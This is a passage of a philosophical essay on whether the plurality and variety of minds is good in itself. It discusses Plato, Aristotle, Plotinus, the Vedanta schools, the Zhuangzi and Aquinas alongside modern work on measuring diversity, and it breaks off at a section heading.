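# Unity and difference between minds: is diversity good in itself?

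## Two kinds of difference, and what it means to value them

Many minds exist, and no two are quite alike. Philosophers and religious thinkers have long disagreed about whether either fact is good in itself. Some regard the separation between people as an illusion or a defect, and hold that ending it would make the world better even if nobody became happier or more peaceful. Others think a world is better simply for having many distinct minds, or minds of many different kinds. The dispute runs from Plato and the Vedanta schools of Indian philosophy to the population ethics of 2026, which compares outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. It now also bears on proposals for how to build AI systems.

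Whether diversity among minds is good in itself involves two questions. One is whether there should be boundaries between minds, and the other is whether minds should be unlike one another. Many arguments settle only one of these. The questions are easy to treat as one because everyone alive is both a separate person and a different sort of person.

### Number and character

Philosophers usually mark the difference by distinguishing qualitative identity from numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* illustrates this with dogs. Qualitative identity is a matter of degree, and two poodles come closer to it than a poodle and a Great Dane do because they share more properties. Numerical identity has no degrees, and each thing is numerically identical only to itself, so two poodles are two dogs however alike they are.

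The same goes for minds. Numerical distinctness means that there are two or more minds, whether or not they are alike. Qualitative variety means that minds, lives or experiences are unlike one another in character. A single pleasant hour is enough to show that the two come apart. Suppose that one person listens to a string quartet, another works on a proof and a third swims in a cold lake. Then change the number of minds, or the character of the experience, or both:

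| | Varied experience | Uniform experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Three minds** | A listener, a mathematician and a swimmer | Three exact copies of the listener, all hearing the same quartet |
| **One merged mind** | A single mind that hears the quartet, works on the proof and feels the cold water | A single mind that only hears the quartet |

Most people would probably choose the top left corner over the bottom right. That choice is weak evidence of what they value, because the two cases differ in both boundaries and variety. We learn more by comparing the three copies with the merged mind that has the varied hour, since people who care about boundaries between minds have a reason to prefer the copies, while those who care about variety have a reason to prefer the merged mind.

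There is some doubt about whether every case in the table is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* notes that it is controversial whether two distinct things can share all their properties. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black described a universe containing only two indistinguishable spheres, and people still argue over whether such a universe could exist. The copies in the table don't depend on the answer, because they differ in location and need to match only in what goes on inside them.

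The number of minds may also be less definite than the table suggests. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, describe fusion (the joining of two or more minds into one) as a matter of degree. A group can share more or fewer of its beliefs and intentions, and more or fewer of its sensations. Partway through the fusion of three minds, there may be no exact answer to whether there are three minds or one.

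### Claims on behalf of union

People who speak against the separation between persons may be making any of these claims:

- The boundary between persons is not real, or not deep. This is a claim about what persons are. Its strongest form is open individualism, the view that all conscious beings are numerically one and the same subject.
- Removing the boundary would be useful. It would bring peace, happiness or some other good.
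- Removing the boundary is good in itself, and not only as a means to peace or happiness. This is the dissolution thesis.

None of these entails another. If all conscious beings are already one subject, there is no boundary between them to remove, only a mistaken belief in one. Someone else might regret the boundary precisely because they think it is real.

Still, it is easy to slide from one claim to the next. Danaher and Petersen quote the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that the separateness of persons goes less deep than we suppose. When he came to believe this, Parfit wrote, "the walls of my glass tunnel disappeared". He was describing how much better he felt after changing his opinion about what persons are, but a reader could take the line as praise for merging minds.

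Danaher and Petersen themselves defend the claim about usefulness. They imagine a collective that offers each of us the chance to merge with it into a hive mind (a group whose members together make up a further mind or agent that matters morally), and they give four reasons to consider the offer. Merging would remove the mental barriers that limit intimacy, increase our power to solve problems and achieve goals, and weaken the habit of favouring oneself. It could also give life meaning by connecting people to something larger. Each reason depends on some further good that merging would bring. If people could have all the intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning they wanted while remaining separate, these reasons would no longer support merging, but a believer in the dissolution thesis would still want it.

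Intimacy is the hard case here. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy requires two people who remain separate, and reply that it is at least disputable why it should. On their account, the wish to get past another person's exterior, taken to its logical extreme, leads to merging. If so, merging is closer to perfect intimacy than to a cause of it, and anyone who values intimacy for its own sake is quite close to the dissolution thesis without stating it.

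### Claims on behalf of plurality

The other side also holds more than one view. The listener, the mathematician and the swimmer help to tell them apart.

- Distinct minds are good in themselves. On this view a copy of the listener adds something just by being another subject, and fusing the three copies into one mind is a loss even if the music sounds exactly the same afterwards.
- Unlike minds are good in themselves. Here the loss comes when the mathematician turns into a second listener. A further copy brings nothing new.
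- The particular persons who exist are good in themselves. Replace the swimmer with a stranger who enjoys life as much and differs from the other two as much. The number of minds is the same and so is the variety, yet on this view the world has lost something that the stranger does not make good.

Valuing distinct minds directly contradicts the dissolution thesis. Valuing particular persons contradicts it only if a person cannot survive fusion, which is disputed. Valuing unlikeness may not contradict it at all, depending on what has to be unlike. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, holds that a world with more varied experience is better, other things being equal, than a world with less. That claim alone does not require the experiences to belong to different subjects, so the merged mind with the varied hour satisfies it as well as the three people do.

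### Good in itself

Whether diversity is good in itself depends on what "good in itself" means. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) explains the phrase with a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, at some point we can only answer that the thing just is good. Whatever ends the chain has intrinsic value, and the things before it are good only for the sake of something else. When they are good as means, their value is instrumental. For example, a varied set of tools has instrumental value because it helps with complicated jobs.

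Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, argued in 1983 that the word "intrinsic" runs two contrasts together. One is between what we value as an end and what we value as a means. The other is between the value a thing has because of its internal properties and the value it has because of its relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, call value as an end "final value" and keep "intrinsic value" for the kind that depends on internal properties. One of their examples, which Baum and Owe (2024) take up in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, is Napoleon's hat. People may treasure the hat for its own sake because Napoleon wore it, in which case its final value depends on its relation to him.

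People may value particular persons in a similar way, for a history that no duplicate shares. It would be odd for a definition to rule that out, so "intrinsic value" here has its older, wider sense, the value a thing has for its own sake, whatever that value rests on. G. E. Moore's isolation test, in which we consider whether a thing would be good if it existed quite alone, fits the narrower sense better.

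What is good also differs from what is good *for* someone. Health is good for a villain, but one can still deny that his health makes the world better. Similarly, fusion might be good for lonely people without being good in itself. The dissolution thesis and its rivals concern what makes the world better.

### Why diversity belongs to collections

Baum and Owe argue that diversity is a property of a "group object", a collection that we treat as one thing. It makes no sense to ask how diverse a single frog is, but we can ask this about a frog and a human together, or about the microorganisms in the frog's gut. A group has diversity as a person has height. Diversity consists in relations between things, but these relations hold inside the group, so they don't prevent diversity from being intrinsically valuable even in the narrow sense. Because diversity belongs to the group, nobody experiences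 it as such. Livermore compares it to equality, which we can also see only by looking at the whole distribution.

The most useful account of what diversity consists of comes from science policy. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, finds the same three components in fields as far apart as ecology and finance:

- *Variety* is the number of kinds.
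- *Balance* is how evenly the members are spread over the kinds.
- *Disparity* is how different the kinds are from one another.

Each is necessary, but none is enough by itself. For example, a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species that include insects, reptiles and mammals.

Stirling combines the components in one formula, D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ. Take two kinds, i and j. Multiply the distance between them (d) by the share of the population that belongs to each (the two p's), then do the same for every other pair of kinds and add up the results. Applied to lives, with distances from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete difference, it gives these scores:

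| Population | D |
|---|---|
| One kind of life only | 0 |
| Two kinds, half each, distance 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Three kinds, a third each, distance 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Three kinds, a third each, distance 4/5 | 4/15 ≈ 0.27 |
| Three kinds, in shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, distance 1 | ≈ 0.09 |

The last population has more kinds than the second but scores far lower, because nearly everyone in it lives the same sort of life. It is close to a monoculture, a world of near-identical copies of one or a few kinds of life or experience.

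The score depends only on each kind's share of the collection, not on the number of members. A billion copies of one person therefore score 0, just as two do, and three unlike people score the same as three billion divided equally among the same three kinds. The score also depends on what we count as a member. If the members are minds, the merged mind scores 0 however rich its inner life. If they are experiences, its hour of music, proof and cold water scores 1/3, the same as the three separate people (taking the three experiences as equal in share and wholly unlike). So the claim that diversity is good gives no reason for boundaries between minds unless we add that the things that ought to differ are minds.

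How far apart two kinds of life are is a matter of judgement. Stirling adds an adjustable exponent to the distances and another to the shares, so that people who disagree about the importance of balance or disparity can see what follows from their own weighting. He doesn't present the formula as the one correct index. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, raises the deeper objection that distances between pairs leave out how the members of each pair resemble each other. He imagines three equally common industries, each employing three occupations. In one case, all three industries share a single occupation, making seven occupations overall. In the other, each pair of industries shares a different occupation, making six. Every pair is equally similar in both cases, so the formula gives 4/15 both times, although the first case arguably contains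 more diversity. Lives could also resemble one another in either of these ways.

Variety in this sense means difference in kind rather than in amount. Baum and Owe point out that people who want to protect species or cultures are thinking of types, whereas a rich family and a poor one differ in how much they have. Someone can therefore value different kinds of lives without wanting some of them to go badly.

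### Many goods and many persons

Value pluralism is a different doctrine with a similar name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, pluralists believe that there are several values which do not reduce to one another or to a single "super value". Monists believe that there is one fundamental value, such as pleasure. Neither position says how many minds there should be. A utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure matters can want billions of separate people to have it, and a pluralist who values knowledge, beauty and pleasure could find all of them in one enormous mind. On Livermore's account, even a monist can value variety, since well-being may be all that matters and it may still matter that well-being comes in many forms.

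Welfarism is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than which. It holds that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of those in it. If it also makes no difference who has that welfare, three contented copies of one person are as good as three contented strangers who are equally well off. Anyone who thinks the strangers are better because they differ from one another must give up welfarism or, as Livermore does, widen it so that the variety of people's experiences counts alongside how well their lives go.

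## Union as the highest good in Greek and Indian thought

In the fifth book of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates makes an early and influential case for unity among people when he argues that the best city is the one most like a single person. Aristotle replied that such a city would no longer be a city. Later philosophers in Greece and India likewise asked whether it is good for many souls to become one, and who would be left to benefit if they did.

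### A city like one person

Socrates says that the greatest good for a city is whatever binds it together and makes it one, and that the greatest evil is whatever makes it many. Shared pleasure and pain bind a city. Citizens become divided when some grieve and others rejoice at the same events, which happens because they call different things "mine". If a man calls only his own house and children "mine", and his neighbour does the same, a fire in the man's house is a disaster for him but may be nothing to his neighbour. So the best city is the one where the most people say "mine" and "not mine" of the same things in the same way. When someone hurts a finger, we say that the man has a pain in his finger, because all of him feels it. A well-governed city would respond like this to whatever happened to any citizen.

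To bring this about, Plato forbids the guardians, the class that rules and defends the city, to own houses or land. They have wives and children in common, so each guardian treats every other as a brother, sister, parent or child. Lawsuits vanish because the guardians have nothing private except their bodies. Plato thinks that if the guardians don't quarrel, the rest of the city won't revolt. The guardians also escape debt and the need to flatter the rich, and live more happily than victors at the Olympic games.

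These benefits make unity good as a means. But Socrates calls unity the greatest good before he has mentioned most of them, and he uses it as the standard for judging his institutions, so Plato seems to value it for its own sake as well. The unity he values is still less than fusion, since two people can grieve over one death and each have their own grief. The guardians keep their separate bodies, and their work remains different from that of cobblers and farmers. The difference Plato wants to remove is in what people care about. His comparison with the finger suggests something stronger, since when a man's finger hurts there is only one subject and one pain. But he asks only that the guardians have one experience of pleasure and pain "so far as practicable", and he doesn't say that becoming one mind would be even better.

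### Aristotle's reply

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues against the premise that more unity is always better for a city. A household is more unified than a city, and a single person is more unified than a household, so if we kept unifying a city, it would become a household and then an individual. He says we ought not to do this even if we could, because it would destroy the city, and the good of a thing must be what preserves it.

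So far this requires only that a city have many members, but Aristotle adds that they must be of different kinds. He contrasts a city with a military alliance, which is useful because of its size even if the allies are all alike, much as a heavier weight is more useful than a lighter one. A city depends on what unlike people give one another in exchange. Even citizens who are naturally equal are made different by their offices, because they take turns ruling and obeying "as if they were no longer the same persons".

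The argument from destruction shows that a completely unified city wouldn't be a city, but people who want to merge may not mind that. An acorn stops being an acorn when it becomes an oak, and few people think this is bad for the acorn. Aristotle therefore needs to show that something worth having is lost with the city. He argues that a household is more self-sufficient than an individual, and a city more so than a household, so if self-sufficiency is desirable, less unity is better than more. On this argument, plurality is good because it provides self-sufficiency, so the objection wouldn't apply to a single being that could provide everything for itself.

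Aristotle also doubts that a city would be unified if all its citizens called the same things "mine", because the word "all" is ambiguous. It could mean that each citizen separately regards the same boy as his own son, which Aristotle says might be fine but is impractical. Or it could mean that the citizens have the boy collectively, as they have a public building. In that case nobody will look after him much, since people neglect what they expect others to take care of. Each citizen will have a thousand sons, and each will equally be everybody else's son. Aristotle thinks it is better to be someone's real cousin than a son of this kind. Affection in such a city would be diluted, like a little sweet wine in a lot of water, because people care most about what is their own and the only one they have.

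Aristotle illustrates the opposite danger, too much union, with the lovers in a speech that Plato gives to the comic playwright Aristophanes in *The Symposium*. In the speech, humans were once round, with four arms, four legs and two faces, and were strong enough to attack the gods. Zeus cut them in two, which weakened them and increased the number of people making offerings. The halves clung together and began to die of hunger because they wouldn't do anything apart. Their descendants still look for their missing halves. They can't explain what they want from each other, though it seems to be something other than sex. Aristophanes says no lover would refuse if the god Hephaestus offered to melt the two into one, so that they would live a single life and be a single soul after death. He defines love as "the desire and pursuit of the whole".

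In this speech, separation is an injury that union heals, which is closer to the dissolution thesis than anything in the argument about cities. The lovers want to be one before they know of any use for it, although Aristophanes also promises that reunion would make the human race happy. Modern philosophers who analyse love as a kind of union still start from this story. It may not be Plato's own opinion, since Socrates then reports a reply from a priestess, Diotima. She says that people love a half or a whole only if it is good, which would mean that lovers don't want wholeness for its own sake. Her example is that people will let a surgeon cut off a diseased hand or foot.

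Aristotle takes the offer literally and says that if two lovers grew together in this way, one or both would certainly perish. Aristophanes can reply that in his story the two were originally one person, so melting them together restores that person. Without the myth, Aristotle's conclusion is harder to avoid. Either one lover absorbs the other or a third person replaces both, and in both cases nobody still has the person they loved.

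Aristotle also complains that Plato makes the city happy at the expense of the guardians. He argues that a city can't be happy unless at least some of its parts are, whereas two odd numbers can add up to an even one. If so, unity can't be good for a city while doing no good to anybody in it. He also compares the over-unified city to a harmony that has passed into unison, or a rhythm reduced to a single foot. This complaint doesn't depend on self-sufficiency. A chord is better than a unison because of how different notes go together, and the same may be true of people. Aristotle does want some unity, and thinks that education should make a community out of the plurality, but he denies that more unity is always better.

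### The soul's return to the One

Plotinus, a third-century CE philosopher, is generally regarded as the founder of Neoplatonism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He asked about the unity of everything, not only of cities. In *Enneads VI,9*, he starts from the claim that a thing exists only to the extent that it is one thing. An army, a flock or a house stops being what it was when it loses its unity. Health, beauty and moral excellence are also forms of unity, in a body, a face or a soul. But none of these is unity itself. A soul is more unified than a choir, yet it reasons, desires and perceives, so it is still multiple. Even pure intellect is double, since it includes a thinker and something thought. Anything with parts depends on those parts, so Plotinus concludes that the first principle can have no parts or internal distinctions. He calls it the One, and also the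 Good.

Aristotle could accept the opening examples without drawing Plotinus's conclusion. A city must be one city in order to exist, but it doesn't follow that it would exist more fully, or be better, if its citizens were less distinct. Plotinus thinks it does follow, because he holds that being and unity come in degrees and increase together.

Plotinus says in the *Selections from The Enneads* that souls have wandered from their source. He traces the evil that has overtaken them to self-will, "primal differentiation" and the wish to belong to themselves, so they return by giving up their distinctness. Material things are separate because they are bodies, but souls and the One are not bodies, and only otherness separates them. The One contains no otherness, so we are present to it as soon as we put ours away. Plotinus compares us to a choir that has turned away from its conductor and sings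 well again once it faces him. Elsewhere in the *Enneads*, he says that a soul in love with the One lays aside every shape it has taken, including the shape that intellect gave it.

Plotinus is less clear about what happens to the individual on arrival. He writes that in the vision "there is no two" and the man is "no longer himself nor self-belonging", like a circle whose centre has come to coincide with another centre. But he also insists that the soul arrives at "its very self", not at nothingness or something alien. The union doesn't last, at least for someone still living in a body, who falls back and may remember it. *Plotinus, mysticism, and mediation* (2004) describes a dispute between interpreters who think the soul keeps its identity and remains distinguishable from the One, and others who think it loses its identity and the One absorbs it. The article defends another reading, on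 which the soul's power of intellect stays active throughout the union.

Plotinus thinks our difference from the One is partly an illusion and partly something to remove. We were never really cut off from the One, but it takes renunciation to stop holding ourselves apart from it. He considers union good in itself and thinks anyone who reaches it has nothing further to look for. He doesn't want to abolish difference everywhere, though, since he explains elsewhere why a good world must have unlike parts.

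Plotinus says that the One needs nothing and is not a good even to itself, but only to beings that can have a share in it. This is a problem for the reading on which the soul is absorbed into the One. If the soul simply became the One, no such being would be left for the union to benefit. Plotinus can still say that the One is the Good, but it is hard to see how the soul has gained anything.

### Three accounts of liberation

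In India, the schools of Vedanta have long argued about this problem. They interpret the Upanishads, the philosophical texts at the end of the Vedas. The schools agree that the highest good for a person is *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth, and that it involves Brahman, the ultimate reality. They disagree about whether a liberated self is one of many selves or the only self that has ever existed.

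Shankara, who probably lived in the eighth century, is the central philosopher of Advaita, or non-dual, Vedanta. The Chandogya Upanishad describes what existed in the beginning as one only, without a second, and tells a student named Shvetaketu "you are that". Shankara reads both statements literally. He holds that Brahman alone is ultimately real and that each person's self is Brahman. There only appear to be many selves, just as one sun appears as many when it is reflected in different bowls of water.

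Liberation is the knowledge that this is so. If I mistake a rope for a snake and then look again, only my mistake goes away, and liberation likewise removes a mistake and leaves everything else as it was. One reason Shankara insists on this is that we want liberation to be permanent. In his commentary on the *Brahma Sutras*, a set of aphorisms on which all the schools comment, he argues that whatever action produces has a beginning and can therefore end. A liberation produced by action would be one more temporary benefit, so permanent liberation has to be something that was already the case.

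Shankara therefore thinks people should recognise that difference is not ultimately real. This puts him closer to open individualism than to the dissolution thesis. Brahman, whose nature is consciousness and bliss, is what has value in itself. Knowing that difference is unreal matters because people without this knowledge suffer and are afraid. The Brihadaranyaka Upanishad says that fear comes from a second being, and describes a first being who was frightened until it realised that nobody else existed.

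Ramanuja, who worked in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, read the same texts and rejected this conclusion. For him, Brahman is a personal God, Vishnu, and individual souls and matter are real and together form God's body. He defines a body as something that a conscious being supports and controls, and that exists for that being's sake. My body isn't a second person, but it isn't identical to me either. In the same way, souls and matter are distinct from God but can't exist independently of him, which is how Ramanuja understands "without a second". A liberated soul knows God without obstruction and shares in his bliss, though not in his power to create and govern the world. For Ramanuja, this communion is good in itself. It removes the soul's ignorance of its dependence on God, but the soul remains distinct.

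Ramanuja keeps much less of the other sort of difference, variety among minds. In the *Vedarthasamgraha*, a summary of his philosophy, he explains that past actions give one soul the body of a god and another that of a human being or an animal. When these effects fall away, the souls all consist of knowledge and bliss, and no difference between them can be put into words. So his liberated souls are many but nearly indistinguishable, rather like the three copies of the listener at the string quartet. Boundaries between minds matter a great deal to him because communion requires them, but variety among minds seems to disappear in the best state.

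Madhva, in the thirteenth century, defended both kinds of difference. His school, Dvaita, or dualism, recognises five real and permanent distinctions: between God and souls, God and matter, one soul and another, souls and matter, and one material thing and another. He divided the Sanskrit of "you are that" differently, so that it reads "you are not that". He also held that each soul has its own innate character. Liberated souls all enjoy as much bliss as they can, but some can enjoy more than others, just as a cup and a barrel can both be full. Madhva argued against those who hope to be saved by claiming to be God, remarking that kings execute people who say "I am the king" and reward people who praise the king's qualities.

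Madhva's main argument is that a thing's difference from other things is part of what it is, rather than an extra feature. Perceiving a pot means perceiving something distinct from the cloth beside it. Without this distinctness, there would be nothing to unite with anything else. Aristotle made a similar argument about cities, and Madhva applies it to everything that exists.

Madhva thus thinks that difference is real and permanent, and that we are liberated partly by recognising it, above all by recognising how far God surpasses us. This doesn't commit him to saying that diversity is good in itself. A permanent fact may be a bad one, and Madhva believes that some souls are by nature bound for endless misery. Some of the differences he defends are also in how much bliss souls have, not in the kind of life they lead.

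### Tasting sugar and becoming sugar

Devotional writers often object to Advaita by saying that they want to taste sugar, not to become sugar. The saying comes from a song ascribed to Ramprasad Sen, an eighteenth-century Bengali poet and devotee of the goddess Kali, though it is credited to several people, most often Ramakrishna, the nineteenth-century Bengali mystic, who repeated it. Ramprasad asks what anyone gains from a liberation in which water mixes with water, and says that becoming sugar is no good when he loves eating it. The song is several centuries later than Ramanuja and Madhva and comes from outside both their schools.

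The worry that union destroys the individual is much older. In the Brihadaranyaka Upanishad, the sage Yajnavalkya tells his wife Maitreyi that the self dissolves into the infinite as a lump of salt dissolves in water, and that after death there is no awareness. She says that he has bewildered her. Ramanuja turned her bewilderment into an argument that what Advaita calls bliss is annihilation. He argued that people seek liberation because they want to be free of suffering, and that they will walk away if told that the "I" will not survive it, even if they are also told that some pure light of consciousness will go on shining.

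Yajnavalkya tells Maitreyi that one can see, smell or know another thing only where there is something like duality. When everything has become the self, he asks, what would one see, and by what means? Shankara develops this in his commentary on the same Upanishad, arguing that the liberated person does not experience the bliss of Brahman. To experience it, the person would have to be something other than Brahman, and then they wouldn't be liberated. Someone who has merged with Brahman is like a handful of water thrown into a pond, with no separate existence from which to know the pond. Shankara therefore reads scriptural references to bliss as descriptions of what Brahman is, not of what anyone enjoys. Sadananda, a later Advaita writer, accordingly lists the tasting of bliss among the four obstacles to the deepest meditation, along with torpor, distraction and attachment, because he thinks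 someone who stops to enjoy the bliss has stopped too early.

The reply is better than it may sound, because Advaita holds that the subject alone remains and that the ego, the "I" that thinks of itself as one among many, disappears. Ramanuja's sufferer is then like a character in a dream who dreads waking up. But it is still hard to say why a consciousness aware of nothing, not even its own happiness, should count as blissful rather than blank. Advaitins appeal to dreamless sleep. People wake and say that they slept happily and knew nothing, which suggests that there can be happiness without an object. Ramanuja uses the same remark against them. People say "*I* slept happily", so he argues that the "I" must have been there too. The remark is poor evidence for either side, since a person who wakes refreshed may just infer that the night went well.

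Even if Advaitins can explain how there could be bliss without anyone tasting it, Ramprasad has another complaint. He loves *eating* sugar. He values a relation between himself and the goddess, and that relation can't exist in a state where only one of them does, however blissful the state is. Advaitins can reply with another of Yajnavalkya's remarks to Maitreyi, that a husband is dear for the sake of the self and not for the sake of the husband. Vidyaranya, a fourteenth-century Advaitin, argued that we love other things conditionally and the self unconditionally, so the self is what we value in everything we love. If that is true, the devotee loses nothing by finding that there is only the self. But this account of love is doubtful, because parents sometimes die for a child they regard as distinct from themselves, and they don't appear to be mistaken about what they care for.

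### Unlike creatures in the Zhuangzi

The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese collection mostly from the fourth to the second centuries BCE, suggests a way of living with difference that requires neither fusion nor fixed natures. In its best-known story, Zhuang Zhou dreams that he is a butterfly, and on waking can't tell whether he is a man who dreamt of being a butterfly or a butterfly now dreaming of being a man. The *Zhuangzi* concludes that there must be some distinction between the two, and calls this the transformation of things. In this view, differences are real, but a thing may later become what it now differs from.

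In another chapter, a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The delighted ruler gave it wine, solemn music and the meat of sacrificial animals. The bird looked dazed, ate nothing and died within three days, because the ruler had fed it as he would have fed himself. The moral in the text is that the early sages didn't expect everyone to have the same abilities or do the same work. A host who was open to the bird would have let it change his idea of hospitality, and the two could have got on without becoming alike. But the story is about what was good for the bird, so it doesn't settle whether a world with both rulers and seabirds is better than a world of equally contented rulers.

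## Why a perfect world would contain unlike things: Aquinas to Leibniz

Philosophers who believed in a perfectly good, all-powerful creator had to explain why he made beetles, moss and gravel instead of just making many of the best kind of creature. Plotinus, the medieval theologians and Leibniz all replied that a world of unlike things is better than a world of only the best things. Their replies are the first sustained defence of variety.

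### A world with nothing missing

In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world because he is good, and a good being envies nothing. He wants everything to be as like himself as possible, and he copies a pattern that contains the forms of all living things. After he makes the immortal beings, the universe is still incomplete because it has no mortal ones, so he has lesser gods make them.

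Arthur Lovejoy (1936), in *The Great Chain of Being*, traced this idea through two thousand years of philosophy and named it the principle of plenitude. In its narrow form, it is the claim that every conceivable kind of living thing exists. Lovejoy also uses the name for what people inferred from this, including the claim that a world is better the more things it contains. Aristotle rejected the narrow claim because he thought that something could be possible without ever being actual. The claim about value could be true even if many conceivable kinds of living thing don't exist.

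Plotinus derives variety from the same One to which he hopes souls will return. Anything that reaches its perfection produces something else, he says, as fire gives off heat, and this production can't stop until every possible thing has a share in the good. In *Ennead* III.2, on providence, he compares people who complain about the lower creatures to someone who blames a painter because not every colour in the picture is beautiful, or who wants a tragedy to have only heroes and no slaves or peasants. He accepts that a fully varied world will also contain conflict, because difference taken to its limit becomes opposition, but he thinks it better for an animal to live and be eaten than never to have lived.

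Lovejoy argues that this tradition had two incompatible ideas of the good. One was a self-sufficient unity, which people approach by turning away from everything else. The other was a goodness that overflows into as many kinds of thing as possible, which people would imitate by adding to the world's variety, as artists do. Christian writers praised God for this overflowing goodness but told people to pursue the self-sufficient unity. One can hold both ideas without strict contradiction, since what is best for a soul may differ from what makes a world good. But if every soul returned to the One and lost its distinctness there, the world would lose some of the variety that was supposed to make it good.

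The principle also threatened God's freedom. In the twelfth century, Peter Abelard argued that God could not have made more or better things than he did, because he would be jealous or unjust if he left out a good thing he could make without effort. Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* became the standard theology textbook, objected that a world beyond improvement would be equal to its creator. After this, theologians had to explain why God would make many kinds of thing without implying that he had to make all of them.

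### What no single creature can represent

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican, discusses variety in *The Diversity among Things in General*, question 47 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He rejects several explanations that would make variety an accident or a punishment. For example, the early Christian theologian Origen held that God created only rational beings, all equal, and that they came to differ because some turned further away from God than others. Aquinas borrows Augustine's reply that, on Origen's view, the sun exists because a soul sinned in a certain way, so if a hundred souls had sinned that way, there would be a hundred suns.

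Aquinas's own argument goes as follows:

1. God creates things in order to share his goodness with them and to represent it through them.
2. No single creature can represent this goodness adequately, because what is simple and undivided in God can exist in creatures only in a divided way.
3. One creature can supply what is lacking in another.
4. So God made many different creatures, and the universe as a whole represents him better than any one of them does.

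Aquinas considers the objection that a single God with a single purpose should produce a single effect. He replies that one means is enough when it fully achieves its end, but no creature fully achieves God's. In the same way, one conclusive proof settles a question, but we may want several arguments when each is only probable. Variety therefore makes up for a limitation in creatures, and God would need only one creature if it could represent everything. Aristotle's appeal to self-sufficiency had the same weakness.

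Aquinas's argument favours new kinds of thing over further copies. He distinguishes things that differ in species from things that differ only in number, and says that difference in number exists for the sake of difference in species. A perishable species has many members because individuals die and the species has to continue. Among imperishable things, one individual for each species is enough. Aquinas also denies that two worlds would be better than one. If they were, three would be better than two, and so on, and nobody can aim at an increase that has no end.

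The argument about worlds shows at most that no number of worlds is best, and it could still be true that more are always better. If there is no limit to the possible kinds of thing, the argument also raises the same problem for variety. As Lovejoy points out, Aquinas says elsewhere that God could add further things to the universe and that this would make it better. Lovejoy thinks that Aquinas's premises require God to create every possible kind, and that Aquinas writes "many" to avoid saying so.

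Human beings are a hard case for Aquinas because he believes that human souls are immortal, so one of them ought to be enough. In question 98 he says instead that where things last forever, the individuals are also part of nature's main purpose, and that God therefore intends the multitude of human souls for its own sake. Here he is directly defending numerical distinctness, but his claim doesn't follow from the argument about representation unless each soul represents something that the others don't.

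### The angel and the stone

Aquinas's best-known remark about variety comes from an earlier work, the commentary on Lombard's *Sentences* that he wrote in the 1250s. He warns there that an angel's superiority to a stone doesn't make two angels better than one of each. Baum and Owe take the line from a 1983 paper by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* places it in distinction 44, question 1, article 2, where Aquinas asks whether God could have made a better universe. The familiar version only rejects an inference, but in the original Aquinas goes on to assert that "two natures are better than one only", and that a universe of angels and other things is better than a universe of angels alone.

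Suppose an angel is worth 10 and a stone is worth 1. If we add up the values, two angels are worth 20, and an angel and a stone are worth 11. The mixed pair is worth more only if the second angel adds less than the stone does, say half a point. That is a very steep drop from the 10 points the first angel adds. It is easier to believe that the millionth angel adds so little, and Aquinas is comparing whole universes, which could contain many angels with or without stones.

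Aquinas's comparison of an angel and a stone with two angels is odd by his own standards. He held that angels are imperishable and that each is therefore the only member of its species, so two angels are already two kinds of thing. The angel and the stone have more disparity, which is the distance between kinds. Baum and Owe similarly suggest that an angel and a stone may be better than an angel and a deity, because the angel and the stone are less alike.

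### Who does the thinking

Aquinas also had to defend the claim that there are many human intellects. Averroes, a twelfth-century philosopher from Muslim Spain, read Aristotle as teaching that all humans share one. In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Spiritualibus Creaturis*, Aquinas asks whether a created spirit consists of matter and form. The question is relevant because many Aristotelians thought that only matter could make two things of the same kind distinct. An intellect has no matter, so nothing seems to distinguish yours from mine. A shared intellect would also explain how a teacher and a pupil can know the same thing. Averroes's doctrine is more modest than open individualism, because people still have their own bodies, senses and imaginations, and the one intellect thinks by using the images in those imaginations.

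Some teachers in Paris, most famously Siger of Brabant, took up Averroes's view. Aquinas replied in 1270 with *On the Unity of the Intellect against the Averroists*. He expects everyone to grant that this individual human being thinks, and asks how that could be so if the intellect is separate from all of us. The Averroists say that the intellect's thoughts are mine because they draw on images in my imagination. Aquinas compares this to someone looking at a coloured wall. The viewer's eye receives a likeness of the wall's colour, but the wall still doesn't see. Likewise, a separate intellect that uses my images may be thinking about what is in me, but I am not thinking. Nor does it help to say that the intellect moves me, because when a carpenter moves a saw, the carpenter builds, not the saw. Aquinas concludes that if there were only one intellect, this individual would not be thinking.

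Aquinas adds that the will belongs to the intellect, so people who shared an intellect would share a will, and nobody could deserve more praise or blame than anyone else. He says the teacher and the pupil know the same thing through separate acts of knowing. He thinks there can be many intellects because each human soul is the form of a particular body.

Siger answered that we can say a human being thinks because the intellect operates inside the body and needs the body's images. We say that a man sees, although strictly his eyes do the seeing. But his eyes belong only to him, whereas the intellect Siger describes belongs equally to his neighbour.

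The argument requires no theology, but it depends on what we count as obvious. Shankara would agree that each of us is aware that thinking is going on, but would deny that this awareness reveals a particular human being as the thinker. Even if Aquinas is right, he has shown only that there are many minds, not that this is good. His point about praise and blame comes closer to showing that it is good, though someone who wants union may welcome the loss of both.

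### Variety with order

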